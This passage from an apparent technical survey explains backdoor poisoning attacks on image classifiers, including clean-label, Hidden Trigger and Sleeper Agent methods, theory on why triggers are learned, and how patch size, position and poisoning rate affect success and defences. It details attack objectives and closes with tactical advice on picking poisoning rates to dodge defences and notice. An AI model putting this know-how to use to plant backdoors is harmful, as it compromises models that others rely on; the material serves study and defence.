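Blending hides the trigger, but a frog labelled "airplane" is still easy to spot. A clean-label attack avoids mislabelled images by altering only images that already belong to the target class. The simplest version would put the white square on 500 photographs of airplanes and leave their labels unchanged.

Training on these pictures does little to make the network use the square, because wings and sky already identify them as airplanes. The loss flattens out as the label's probability rises, just as it does in patch optimisation. The gradient that raises the airplane logit is therefore about 15 times as large for a ship labelled "airplane" with an airplane probability of 4.7% as for a real airplane with a probability of 93.5%. Early in training, before the network can recognise airplanes, using the square would reduce the loss more, but so would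 using wings and sky, which are common across the whole class, while the square is on only a tenth of it.

Poisoning only the target class also limits how many images the attacker can alter. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so the attacker can alter at most that share. Altering 1% of the training set means altering a tenth of the target class.

### Making airplanes harder to recognise

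Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry made the images in their label-consistent attack harder to classify before adding the trigger, so that the classifier would rely more on the trigger. According to Saha and colleagues, the three either reduced image quality or used adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to many pixels that lead a classifier away from the correct class.

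For an airplane image, the attacker would use an already trained network to find changes that lower the airplane probability, then paste the white square on the changed image and keep the label "airplane". A person still sees an airplane, but if the changes cut the airplane probability to 5%, the loss is back to about 3 and the square becomes a useful clue again. At test time, the attacker adds only the square to an image of a ship or frog.

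Yang and colleagues let the perturbation change each colour value by up to 8 levels and poisoned 5% of the training set, or half of the target class. The attack success rate was 88.52% and clean accuracy was 91.77%. Zhu and colleagues report 95.44% success with a default poisoning rate of 10%. If this is a share of the whole training set, as in their definition, they altered every image in the target class.

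The trigger remains visible in these training images. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tested a fainter one in *Sleeper Agent*. They altered 1% of the training images and reduced the opacity of the changes until no colour value moved by more than 16 levels. The attack's success rate averaged only 3.66% over three kinds of network. The higher rates above came from many more altered images, and the patch did not have to be nearly invisible. The low rate for faint triggers means that the attack, as originally designed, depends on nobody noticing the same mark on hundreds of airplanes.

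### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

In the Hidden Trigger attack, no training image contains the patch. Saha and colleagues designed it for a victim who downloads a trained network and trains only the last layer on new data, keeping the other layers fixed. The attacker knows the downloaded network, so he can compute its features, the numbers that the fixed layers pass to the last one.

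Starting from a photograph a of an airplane, he looks for an altered photograph z whose features match those of s′, a ship with the trigger:

minimise ‖φ(z) − φ(s′)‖², with |zᵢ − aᵢ| < 16 for every colour value i

Here φ stands for the fixed layers, and the double bars measure the distance between two lists of features. The condition keeps z looking like the original airplane, but the features passed to the last layer are close to those of a ship with the patch. When the victim trains that layer with z correctly labelled as an airplane, it learns to classify ships with the patch as airplanes too.

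Matching the altered images to one triggered ship would make an attack that works only on that ship, so Saha and colleagues optimised many altered images together. At each step they drew new source images, pasted the trigger on them and paired each altered image with a triggered one that had similar features. They then adjusted each altered image to bring its features closer to those of its paired image, and undid any change beyond the limit.

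The CIFAR-10 attack used 800 altered images, made with 10,000 steps of this procedure. They lowered accuracy on patched images to 18.2% in the two-class tests described earlier. The victim had 1,500 ordinary images per class, so if all 800 altered images went into the training set, they made up about a third of the target class, a far larger share than the dirty-label attack needs.

The attack also weakens when the victim trains more of the network, because the features no longer match. In a test on ImageNet photographs, accuracy on patched source images was 50.4% when only the last layer was trained and 64.6% when three layers were trained from scratch. When Souri and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered, Hidden Trigger succeeded on 4.09% of patched images on average.

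### Sleeper Agent and training from scratch

Souri and colleagues designed Sleeper Agent for this harder case, in which the victim trains a new network and the attacker may make only small changes to correctly labelled images. The best changes would cause the finished network to make the most mistakes on triggered images. Calculating them exactly is not feasible for a deep network, because the attacker would have to follow the effect of every change through the entire training run.

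Sleeper Agent uses the gradients of training instead. A gradient shows how the loss changes with each weight, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Let g_P be the average gradient from the altered airplanes with their correct labels. Let g_T be the gradient that would come from triggered ships labelled "airplane", which the attacker cannot put in the training set. He adjusts the airplanes to minimise:

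1 − (g_P · g_T) / (‖g_P‖·‖g_T‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The whole expression is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. When it is close to 0, a training step on the altered airplane images changes the weights in nearly the same direction as a step on mislabelled ship images with the trigger. Training on the altered images therefore has much of the effect of dirty-label poisoning, even though they are correctly labelled and have no visible patch.

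The attacker computes these gradients on his own network, called a surrogate. He first trains it on clean data and selects the target-class images that produce the largest gradients. He then adjusts those images over 250 steps, stopping at four evenly spaced points to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data. Without retraining, he would be fitting the changes to a network trained only on clean data, while the victim's network will have trained on poisoned images.

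In the main CIFAR-10 test, Souri and colleagues altered 1% of the training images, changing each colour value by at most 16 levels. The surrogate and the victim's network had the same design but started from different random weights. The trigger was a small colourful patch, and each attack had one source class and one target class.

| Network | Accuracy after clean training | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success |
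|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.31 | 92.16 | 85.27 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.19 | 88.03 | 72.92 |
| VGG11 | 89.00 | 88.70 | 75.15 |

Sleeper Agent averaged 80.47% in the comparison where Hidden Trigger and the label-consistent attack averaged about 4%. That comparison used Sleeper Agent's own setting, so it doesn't show that the older attacks fail in the conditions they were made for.

Choosing the images and retraining both raise the attack's success rate substantially. With neither, and with the patch at random positions, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 33.95% of the time. Retraining alone raised this to 59.42%, selecting images alone to 63.49%, and the two together to 85.27%. Success also depends on how much the attacker can change the images. When the limit was 8 levels instead of 16, the success rate fell to 37.32%.

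The attacker does better if he knows what kind of network the victim will train. Images made with one ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded only 29.10% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11. Using several surrogates of different designs helped. Images made with two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 surrogates succeeded 70.30% of the time on ResNet-18 and 46.48% on VGG11, neither of which was among the surrogates.

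The share of patched images on which the attack succeeds also varies between pairs of classes, from almost all to very few. Souri and colleagues suggest that some classes are difficult to attack because their objects are so large that they dominate the picture even with the patch in place.

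## Why the network learns the trigger and keeps its clean accuracy

In a dirty-label attack, the white square is the best predictor of the poisoned images' labels, so a network that detects it can assign those labels without recognising what the images show. The square looks the same in every poisoned image, whereas ships and frogs vary in shape, colour and background, and a network needs many examples to recognise them. Ordinary photographs rarely contain the square, so responding to it hardly changes how the network classifies them.

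### Why training finds the square early

A very simple classifier shows how this happens. Suppose each logit is just a weighted sum of the 3,072 inputs and all the weights start at zero, so every class gets a probability of 10%. Suppose also that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that someone has subtracted the average value at each pixel, a common step before training. One training image then changes the airplane weights in proportion to:

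(a − p)·x

Here a is 1 if the image's label is "airplane" and 0 otherwise, p is the airplane probability, and x is the list of inputs.

The attacker adds 500 images with the square, and for each one a − p is 0.9. White is about 0.5 above the average, so each poisoned image raises the weights at the corner pixels by 0.45, and all 500 raise them by 225. Outside the square, the poisoned images differ from one another, so their positive and negative values mostly cancel.

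The clean images have little effect on the corner weights. For the 5,000 real airplanes a − p is 0.9, and for the 45,000 other images it is −0.1. If corner colour is unrelated to class, the corner inputs average zero in both groups and the total change is zero. But many airplanes have bright sky in the corner, so the changes don't cancel completely. The corner weights grow from the first step and level off once the airplane probability on the poisoned images approaches 1, because a − p is then close to 0.

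A weighted sum would lose some clean accuracy, since a fairly bright corner would also raise the airplane logit. A deeper network can avoid this with a ReLU, a function that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit could add up the 27 corner values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, subtract 26 and apply a ReLU. The white square gives 27 − 26 = 1. Nine grey-blue water pixels add up to 9.5, so the output is 0. If the unit feeds into the airplane logit with a weight of 6, the square raises that logit by 6 and the water leaves it unchanged. Training need not produce exactly this unit, but a network can respond in this way strongly to the square and not at all to most photographs.

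### Loss curves on CIFAR-10

If the trigger is an easy shortcut, the loss should fall sooner on poisoned images than on clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 10%. They trained WRN-16-1 networks and plotted the average training loss separately for clean and poisoned images.

In all nine cases, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs (passes through the training set). For six attacks, including BadNets, a blended pattern and the label-consistent attack, it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss fell faster for attacks with higher success rates, and also when the poisoning rate was raised.

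The loss fell more slowly for the other three attacks. SIG adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, in which the object already predicts the label. The other two, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack, work through the network's internal features. Even for these, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones.

A 10% poisoning rate favours fast learning, because the network trains on 5,000 triggered images in every epoch. At the 0.1% rate that Yang and colleagues used, it trains on 50 per epoch and would need 100 epochs to reach 5,000. Their attack still succeeded almost every time, so a network can learn the trigger from few examples, but perhaps not within two epochs. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which networks were more accurate on clean images early in training. They note that it covered only simple BadNets attacks, but their own BadNets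 curve shows the opposite. A difference in poisoning rate or training settings might explain this. They also trained without data augmentation, such as random shifts and flips, because it weakens backdoors.

The curves show averages, so they can hide poisoned images whose loss stays high. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have a low loss. Li and colleagues therefore found that discarding low-loss images didn't work, and designed a training method that widens the gap between clean and poisoned losses. Early in training, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5 (a probability of about 61% for its label), the method reverses the gradient to push the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near 0.5, but the network learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss drops below it anyway. The method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and later trains the network to get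 their labels wrong, which breaks the link between trigger and target class.

### Room for a second classifier

A network can learn the shortcut without losing clean accuracy only if it has enough capacity to learn both tasks. Manoj and Blum (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They assume two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data, and that the learner could find a classifier that labels all ordinary data correctly. They also assume that the learner always picks a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, and that the trigger doesn't change an image's true class.

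Memorisation capacity measures a learner's spare room. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the learner can label freely. One such set could be all photographs with a particular stamp. The learner can label the k sets freely if, for every way of assigning labels to them, it has a classifier available that gives those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data with probability 1.

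A backdoor attack that meets Manoj and Blum's conditions for success exists if and only if the capacity for sets of stamped images is at least one. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates the theory, adds that a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k different backdoors at once.

The handwritten digits in *BadNets* give a simple example because one corner of the image is always dark. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values and predicts "even" when the total is positive. The corner pixel is 0 in every ordinary digit, so its weight doesn't affect their totals. If the lowest total for an odd digit is −5, a corner weight of 6 makes the classifier label every odd digit "even" when the attacker sets the corner pixel to 1.

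Manoj and Blum prove a general version for linear classifiers, which classify by a weighted sum of this kind. If the data vary in only s of d possible directions, a trigger that points in an unused direction works. When d is large enough compared with s, a random direction also works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data.

The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is of the order of:

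(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so the poisoned share can be tiny if the clean set is large. However, for a linear classifier with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, V is 3,073, so with ε at 1% the formula gives more than 300,000 poisoned examples, times an unspecified constant. Yang and colleagues needed only 50. The theory explains why a backdoor can coexist with high clean accuracy, but it does not give a useful estimate of how many images an attacker needs.

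Spare room also depends on the learner's requirements. Manoj and Blum consider a linear learner that requires every training example to lie at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the boundary between the classes. If the trigger moves examples by no more than the margin of the clean data, and there are enough poisoned examples, no classifier can fit the whole training set with that margin. This failure would reveal that something was wrong.

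### A single poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. Their attacker has seen none of the training data and knows only general facts such as the number of examples n, the type of model, the training settings and the greatest length R of any clean example, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs.

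For a linear classifier with weights f, the learner minimises:

½‖f‖² + C·Σ max(0, 1 − y·(f·x))

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every example for which y(f·x) is less than 1. Here f·x is the example's score, the label y is 1 or −1, and the constant C sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker adds one example of length r in a random direction, with the label 1.

As long as this example scores below 1, it contributes C·r to the weights along its own direction. The clean examples can pull the weights the other way by at most C·n·τ·R, where τ is the largest cosine between the poisoned example and any clean one. The score of the poisoned example is r times the resulting weight, so it reaches 1 if:

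C·r·(r − n·τ·R) ≥ 1

A large enough r always satisfies this condition. If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, τ is 0 and a length of 1/√C is enough. The clean examples then get exactly the same scores as without the attack. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an extra input feature that was 0 in all the clean data. On 100 test examples, the predictions of the clean and poisoned linear models matched to two decimal places.

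For a random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, τ has to be about 0.09 to hold for all 50,000 images with high probability. The formula then requires a poisoned example about 4,500 times as long as the longest clean image, and no valid image is that large. The bound is so high because it assumes that every one of the 50,000 images counteracts the attack as much as possible.

In practice, much less was enough. Peinemann and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers to tell CIFAR-10's vehicles from its animals. Measured as a vector, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, yet the network gave the attacker's label to every test image with the trigger. Across their datasets, performance on clean data stayed the same or fell modestly.

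But the trigger in this experiment, measured as a vector of pixel values, was about four times as long as the longest clean image. A change that large pushes pixel values outside their valid range and overwhelms the image, whereas the white square leaves 99% of the pixels unchanged. The proof for ReLU networks depends on such strong triggers. It covers networks without biases (the constants that layers usually add), where doubling the input doubles the output, so the image underneath hardly matters if the trigger is strong enough. The proof also assumes very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values.

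Neither theory therefore proves anything about a CIFAR-10 ResNet. It has ten classes and convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position. A patch also replaces pixels instead of adding a fixed amount to them. Manoj and Blum's theorem also assumes a learner that always finds the best fit, while real training takes small gradient steps and may not reach that fit.

### A direction for the trigger

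Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the trigger inside ViT-B/16 models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. It makes its prediction from an extra class token, which collects information from the others.

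They ran pairs of images through each model, one with the trigger and one without, and averaged the difference in the model's internal values at each layer:

r = average of (values with trigger − values without trigger)

The result is a direction that represents the trigger. To test whether it really controls the backdoor, they intervened in three ways:

- They added r to the internal values for clean images, to see whether the model would predict the target class.
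- They subtracted r from the values for triggered images, to see whether the model would return to the correct class.
- They changed the weights so that the layers could no longer write anything along r, using W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where W is a layer's output weights and r̂ is r scaled to length 1.

The table gives averages over the models in which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. For the first two interventions, it gives the results of changing all tokens. All figures except the number of models are percentages.

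| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Attack success, unmodified model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Clean images sent to the target class by adding r | 96.5 | 87.5 | 99.5 |
| Triggered images corrected by subtracting r | 70.6 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| Attack success after the weight change | 0.3 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
| Clean accuracy before the weight change | 95.4 | 78.6 | 70.7 |
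| Clean accuracy after the weight change | 93.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 |

The weight change is the most informative test. On CIFAR-10 it nearly eliminated the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, so ordinary classification depends little on this direction. This resembles the unused direction in the linear theory, but the evidence here comes from measurements on trained networks. The changed models classified 84.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The average attack success rate was higher on CIFAR-100 because of the blended attack; the rate for every other attack fell below 5%.

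Adding r in an early layer gives weaker evidence. The internal values there still closely follow the image, so adding the average effect of a patch is much like pasting the patch onto the picture. Changing only the class token avoids this problem, but it made the network classify just 59.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images as the target class.

Changing the class token at different layers also shows where in the network the trigger starts to matter. The change had little effect in early layers, and then the success rate rose sharply over two or three layers. This rise came in later layers for fixed patterns such as the white square than for faint distortions spread over the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a model can detect a spread-out distortion in each token separately, but must detect different things at different positions to recognize a fixed pattern. Their method requires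 knowing the trigger, so it can explain a known backdoor but can't find an unknown one.

A convolutional network gives similar results. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner and a 10% poisoning rate. They averaged the square's effect on the features that feed the last layer, then moved the features of 100 clean images in that direction. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. At intermediate distances, the probability varied widely from image to image.

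### Patterns the attacker did not plant

A network can learn the shortcut without learning the exact trigger. In the example above, the unit subtracted 26 from the sum of the corner values, but subtracting 20 would fit most training data about as well. A unit that subtracted 20 would also respond to a pale yellow square with colour values (255, 255, 150), whose corner values add up to 23.3. Training would correct this only if the training data included pale yellow squares with other labels.

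Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, built new triggers from poisoned classifiers without using the original trigger or the training data. They used larger photographs from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 images. They first made each classifier less sensitive to tiny changes by adding random noise to many copies of an image, removing the noise with a second network and taking the most common prediction. They then computed changes to test images that would make this smoothed classifier misclassify them.

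With poisoned classifiers, the changed images contained conspicuous patches of colour, often similar to the original trigger's. Such patches were much rarer with clean classifiers. A person picked out a patch from a poisoned classifier's images and either cropped it or made a plain square of the same colour, and the result served as a trigger for other images. The table shows the success rates in percent for 30×30 triggers, with random crops from the changed images as a comparison.

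| Attack | Classes | Original trigger | New trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60 | 98.80 | 20.39 |
| BadNets | 5 | 72.60 | 89.20 | 11.02 |
| Hidden Trigger | 2 | 94.00 | 99.80 | 14.93 |
| Hidden Trigger | 5 | 74.55 | 82.30 | 14.32 |
| Label-consistent | 2 | 90.00 | 93.80 | 8.23 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 58.95 | 67.90 | 18.02 |

The new triggers did better than the planted one in every row. The tests were small, with 50 images for two classes and 200 for five. Sun and colleagues chose the patches by hand and acknowledge that their experience may have helped. Colour doesn't fully explain the results. When the original trigger was black and white and the images showed pandas, no distinct colour patch appeared, but two cropped patterns still succeeded 88.60% and 83.00% of the time, compared with 75.80% for the original.

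An optimised patch can also fool a clean classifier, so these results need to be compared with results on clean networks. In a user study, five people who were new to backdoors applied the method to classifiers from TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned networks. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This is good evidence that poisoning made the networks respond to a family of patterns. The patches still caused some errors in clean networks. Sun and colleagues show two clean TrojAI classifiers that classified more than half of the patched images correctly, but nearly half could have been misclassified.

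### Alternative triggers on CIFAR-10

Abad, Franch and colleagues looked for alternative triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Theirs are not reusable patches. For every image they computed a separate change to all the pixels, by at most 32 of the 255 levels, in 200 small steps that increase:

log p_y(x) + β·(φ(x)·d)

The first term raises the probability of the target class y. The second, weighted by β, moves the features φ(x) along d, the direction in which the original trigger shifts them.

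At a 10% poisoning rate, the white square succeeded on 97.30% of images with ResNet-18 and 98.23% with VGG-19. The alternative triggers succeeded on 99.78% and 99.34%, respectively. In models with three other kinds of planted trigger, the alternatives succeeded on 92.36% to 100% of images. On clean classifiers, the original triggers succeeded on about 10% of images, the rate expected by chance.

Abad and colleagues then applied defences to the ResNet-18 models. NAD, which retrains a network to imitate a clean one, cut the white square's success rate to 8.92%, but new alternative triggers still succeeded on 63.38% of images. After BAN, which retrains a network while disturbing its internal units, the white square succeeded on 11.73% of images and new alternative triggers on 80.88%. The researchers also retrained both networks on images with the original trigger and correct labels. This made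 the white square almost useless, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

They conclude that the defences block the planted trigger but leave the backdoor in place. However, they do not compare these results with the same search on clean classifiers, and the 10% figure applies only to the original triggers. Unpoisoned CIFAR-10 networks are generally easy to fool with small changes computed for each image. With ResNet-18, one of the planted triggers, a slight warping of the image, succeeded on only 60.29% of images, while the alternatives succeeded on all of them. One would expect this gap if many of the alternatives were ordinary adversarial examples that did not need the backdoor.

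The second term in the formula is meant to rule this out, but it may not. The features φ feed directly into the last layer, where d strongly raises the target class's logit. Any change that makes the network predict the target class is therefore likely to move the features partly along d. Karayalçin and colleagues saw this in a CIFAR-10 vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor and a 10% poisoning rate. They made small changes to clean images so that the network would assign them to any wrong class, and compared the effects with the backdoor direction. For images that ended up in the target class, the average cosine was 0.04 in layer 8 and 0.35 in layer 11. They attribute most of the similarity in the late layers of patch-backdoored models to the prediction itself.

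When Abad and colleagues searched for changes that would make the backdoored ResNet-18 models give any wrong answer, the target class was among the least common results, so the backdoor was not the easiest way to fool them. A network can therefore respond to many patterns resembling the trigger without every change to an image pushing it towards the target class.

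## How size, position, colour and poisoning rate change the result

Some patches are much harder to plant than others. *SoK* (Abad et al., 2023) tested how the attack depends on the patch's size, position and colour, the poisoning rate and the kind of network. The study varied all of these together, which is useful because the effect of one factor often depends on the others.

### The patches and the networks

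Abad and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with dirty-label poisoning of 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the images. The patches were plain black, white or medium green squares in three sizes, placed in one of the four corners or in the middle. This gave 180 combinations for each network. They repeated each combination five times, producing 3,600 backdoored classifiers for CIFAR-10 alone.

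The patches were 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width. The images had been enlarged from 32×32 to 128×128 pixels, so the table also gives each size at the original scale.

| Patch width | Side at 128×128 | Share of the area | Equivalent side at 32×32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 5 pixels | 0.16% | 1.3 pixels |
| 6% | about 8 pixels | 0.36% | 1.9 pixels |
| 8% | about 10 pixels | 0.64% | 2.6 pixels |

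Even the largest of these covers less of the picture than a 3×3-pixel square on an original 32×32 image, which takes up 9.4% of the width and 0.9% of the area.

The attack reduced clean accuracy very little at any poisoning rate. The table repeats the figures from the first section and adds those for the three intermediate rates, all in percent and averaged over all the patches.

| Network | No poisoning | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
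|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 96.88 | 96.68 | 96.61 | 96.58 | 96.56 |
| VGG-19 | 93.02 | 92.87 | 92.90 | 92.85 | 92.77 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.54 | 92.38 | 92.33 | 92.22 | 92.18 |
| AlexNet | 85.17 | 84.89 | 84.68 | 84.52 | 84.40 |

The accuracy loss grew with the poisoning rate but stayed below one percentage point. It can be larger on a harder dataset such as Tiny ImageNet, where ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 83.96% to 81.90% at a 2% poisoning rate.

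### Patch size

Patch size had the clearest effect. With a black patch in the bottom right corner and a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate on ResNet-152 rose from about 40% to over 90% when the patch grew from 6% to 8% of the image width, a 78% increase in area. For GoogLeNet, with a black patch in the top right corner, a larger patch raised the success rate from around 10% to more than 80%.

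Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than the poisoning rate. The ranges they tested are comparable in that going from 4% to 8% of the width quadruples the patch's area, and going from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of poisoned images. However, once a large patch succeeds almost every time, poisoning more images can hardly raise its success rate. The poisoning rate will therefore look unimportant in any experiment that includes patches large enough to work easily.

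A larger patch probably works better because it has a greater effect on the features that the network computes. Abad and colleagues compared the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer for the same image with and without a black patch in the bottom right corner. The 8% patch changed this output much more visibly than the 4% patch. The larger patch could also reach a high success rate, while the smaller one stayed below 20%. The layer comparison used only one image, so it illustrates the explanation but does not establish it.

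### Position

Patches smaller than 8% worked about equally well in any corner but mostly failed in the middle. Their success rate there was around 10% on every network except AlexNet, and a trigger with no effect can reach that rate when there are ten classes. At 8%, position made almost no difference. The most successful combination that Abad and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 was an 8% green patch in the middle at a poisoning rate of 2%.

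CIFAR-10 photographs usually show the object in the middle, so a small patch there sits on fur, feathers or metal that varies from image to image. The patch may be harder to detect there than against a plainer background in the corner. Abad and colleagues give a similar explanation for handwritten digits, where a patch in the middle overlaps the digit.

The pattern reverses on Tiny ImageNet, where patches generally worked in the middle and failed in the corners. The paper attributes this to objects being less centred in that dataset. This could explain why the middle is no longer a bad place for a patch, but not why the corners stop working. An attacker therefore can't assume that the best position on CIFAR-10 will work well on other datasets.

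### Colour

The patch's colour affected the attack's success on some networks. On GoogLeNet, with a 4% patch and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the success rate was 10% for a black patch in the top right corner and almost 90% for a white patch in the bottom left. Because the position changed too, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour. Abad and colleagues also compared small black and white patches that were both in the top right corner, and again found white more effective on GoogLeNet. This is better evidence that colour matters, although they give no figures for it.

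Small black and white patches in the middle of the image failed on every network except AlexNet, and the study reports that only green ones worked. The green's colour values, (102, 179, 92), were randomly generated. Black and white areas are common in photographs of animals and vehicles, so this green may have been more distinctive.

The effect of contrast with the background is clearer in the results for handwritten digits. Black patches in the corners rarely worked because the corners of the digit images are already black, while white patches worked well. CIFAR-10 images have no such uniform background, and no colour was best for every network and position.

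### Poisoning rate

The attack success rate generally rose with the poisoning rate, and it rose most for small patches. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, VGG-19 had the highest success rate of the four networks, but GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 caught up as the poisoning rate increased.

Subtler triggers needed more poisoned images. Abad and colleagues also tested WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and SSBA, which covers it with a faint pattern that differs from image to image. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, WaNet reached at most 12% success and SSBA at most 50%. At the highest rates, these figures rose to 59% and 90%, compared with 99% for the patch. Covering a large area evidently doesn't help much if the change at each pixel is hard to detect.

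Wu and colleagues tested in *BackdoorBench* whether choosing images carefully lets an attacker poison fewer of them. At poisoning rates of 1% and 10%, they poisoned images that a normally trained network was unsure about, using three measures of uncertainty. In most cases this worked no better than picking images at random. The best measure selected images whose two most probable classes had similar probabilities.

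### Frozen layers and the choice of network

Abad and colleagues froze most of the weights in GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 at their values from ImageNet training. During the poisoned training, they updated only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. Freezing weights is a common way to save computation, but it means that the network must detect the trigger mainly with features it learned for other purposes.

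When Abad and colleagues trained only AlexNet's last layer, the attack's success rate was nearly 0%. Unlike the other networks, AlexNet has no batch-normalisation layers, so it couldn't adjust its features to the patch when only the last layer was trainable. They then unfroze the layers one at a time, starting from the end, and the success rate rose sharply once all three fully connected layers were trainable. They trained those three layers in the main experiments.

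Even with three trainable layers, AlexNet was the most resistant network, and VGG-19 was usually the most vulnerable. Abad and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity can store more patterns, including those from a small part of the training data. But in these experiments most of VGG-19's weights could not change, while most of AlexNet's could. The two networks also end in very similar fully connected layers, the larger of which have 4,096 units each. They differ in where they apply dropout, which switches off random units during training. Abad and colleagues suspect this contributes but are not sure.

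*BackdoorBench* also provides evidence against capacity as a general explanation. Wu and colleagues found that, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the BadNets patch worked especially well on VGG-19, which agrees with *SoK*. Blended patterns worked about equally well on VGG-19, PreAct-ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. VGG-19 was generally less vulnerable than the other two to triggers that vary from image to image, such as WaNet's warping. If spare capacity were the main reason for VGG-19's vulnerability to the patch, it should have been more vulnerable to these triggers as well. VGG-19 seems to be particularly good at detecting small fixed squares.

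### Training the whole network

Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains a network from scratch. Their own evidence is indirect, because it comes from unfreezing layers of pretrained networks, but experiments in which every weight can change support their conclusion.

Yang and colleagues planted a 3×3 patch in ResNet-18 networks with only 50 poisoned images, a poisoning rate one fifth of the lowest in *SoK*. They trained all the weights for 100 epochs. They were aiming for a success rate of about 90%, and the patch did much better, so fewer images might have been enough. The somewhat larger, multicoloured patch and the longer training may explain part of the difference from *SoK*.

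The number of poisoned images the attack needed still depended on the trigger. A faint chessboard pattern across the whole image, changing pixel values by 3 of the 255 levels, reached 99.94% attack success with 250 poisoned images. WaNet's warping reached 84.46% with 2,500. So the ranking from *SoK*, in which a patch needs fewer poisoned images than a warp, also holds when the whole network is trainable.

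The poisoning rate needed also depends on the dataset. On a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images, or 200, with a 5×5 patch, and the attack succeeded 95.69% of the time. On German traffic signs, a 3×3 patch on 0.1% of the images, about 39, succeeded 97.90% of the time. A claim that 0.1% is enough therefore applies only to a particular trigger, network and dataset.

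### When more poisoning helps the defender

Across the range tested in *SoK*, a higher poisoning rate helps the attacker, and the only drawback is a slight loss of clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested a wider range on CIFAR-10 (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%) using PreAct-ResNet18, and measured success before and after applying defences. Without a defence, success rose with the rate in most cases. After some defences, it rose at first and then fell, so an attack with 5% poisoning succeeded more often than one with 10%.

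This can happen during fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images. Wu and colleagues used clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Before fine-tuning, a network with 5% poisoning classified 99% of these images correctly, so there were few errors to correct. A network with 10% poisoning classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed its weights more and damaged the backdoor in the process.

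Other defences rely on signs of the backdoor, which get stronger with more poisoning. The training method from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, described in the previous section, sets aside the images with the lowest loss early in training as likely poisoned. Wu and colleagues applied it to the label-consistent attack and had it set aside 500 images. None of the 500 were poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, but all of them were at 10%.

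A third example is ANP, which removes units that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Against SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, ANP removed 328 units at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. At the 10% rate, the features of the poisoned images no longer formed a separate cluster.

However, attack success mostly kept rising with the poisoning rate against defences that try to filter out poisoned images, because these defences miss some of the images, and miss more when more are present. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the victim will use therefore can't tell whether extra poisoning will help. The lowest rate that works is often the safer choice, and also leaves fewer mislabelled pictures for someone to find.

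### Moving the patch after training

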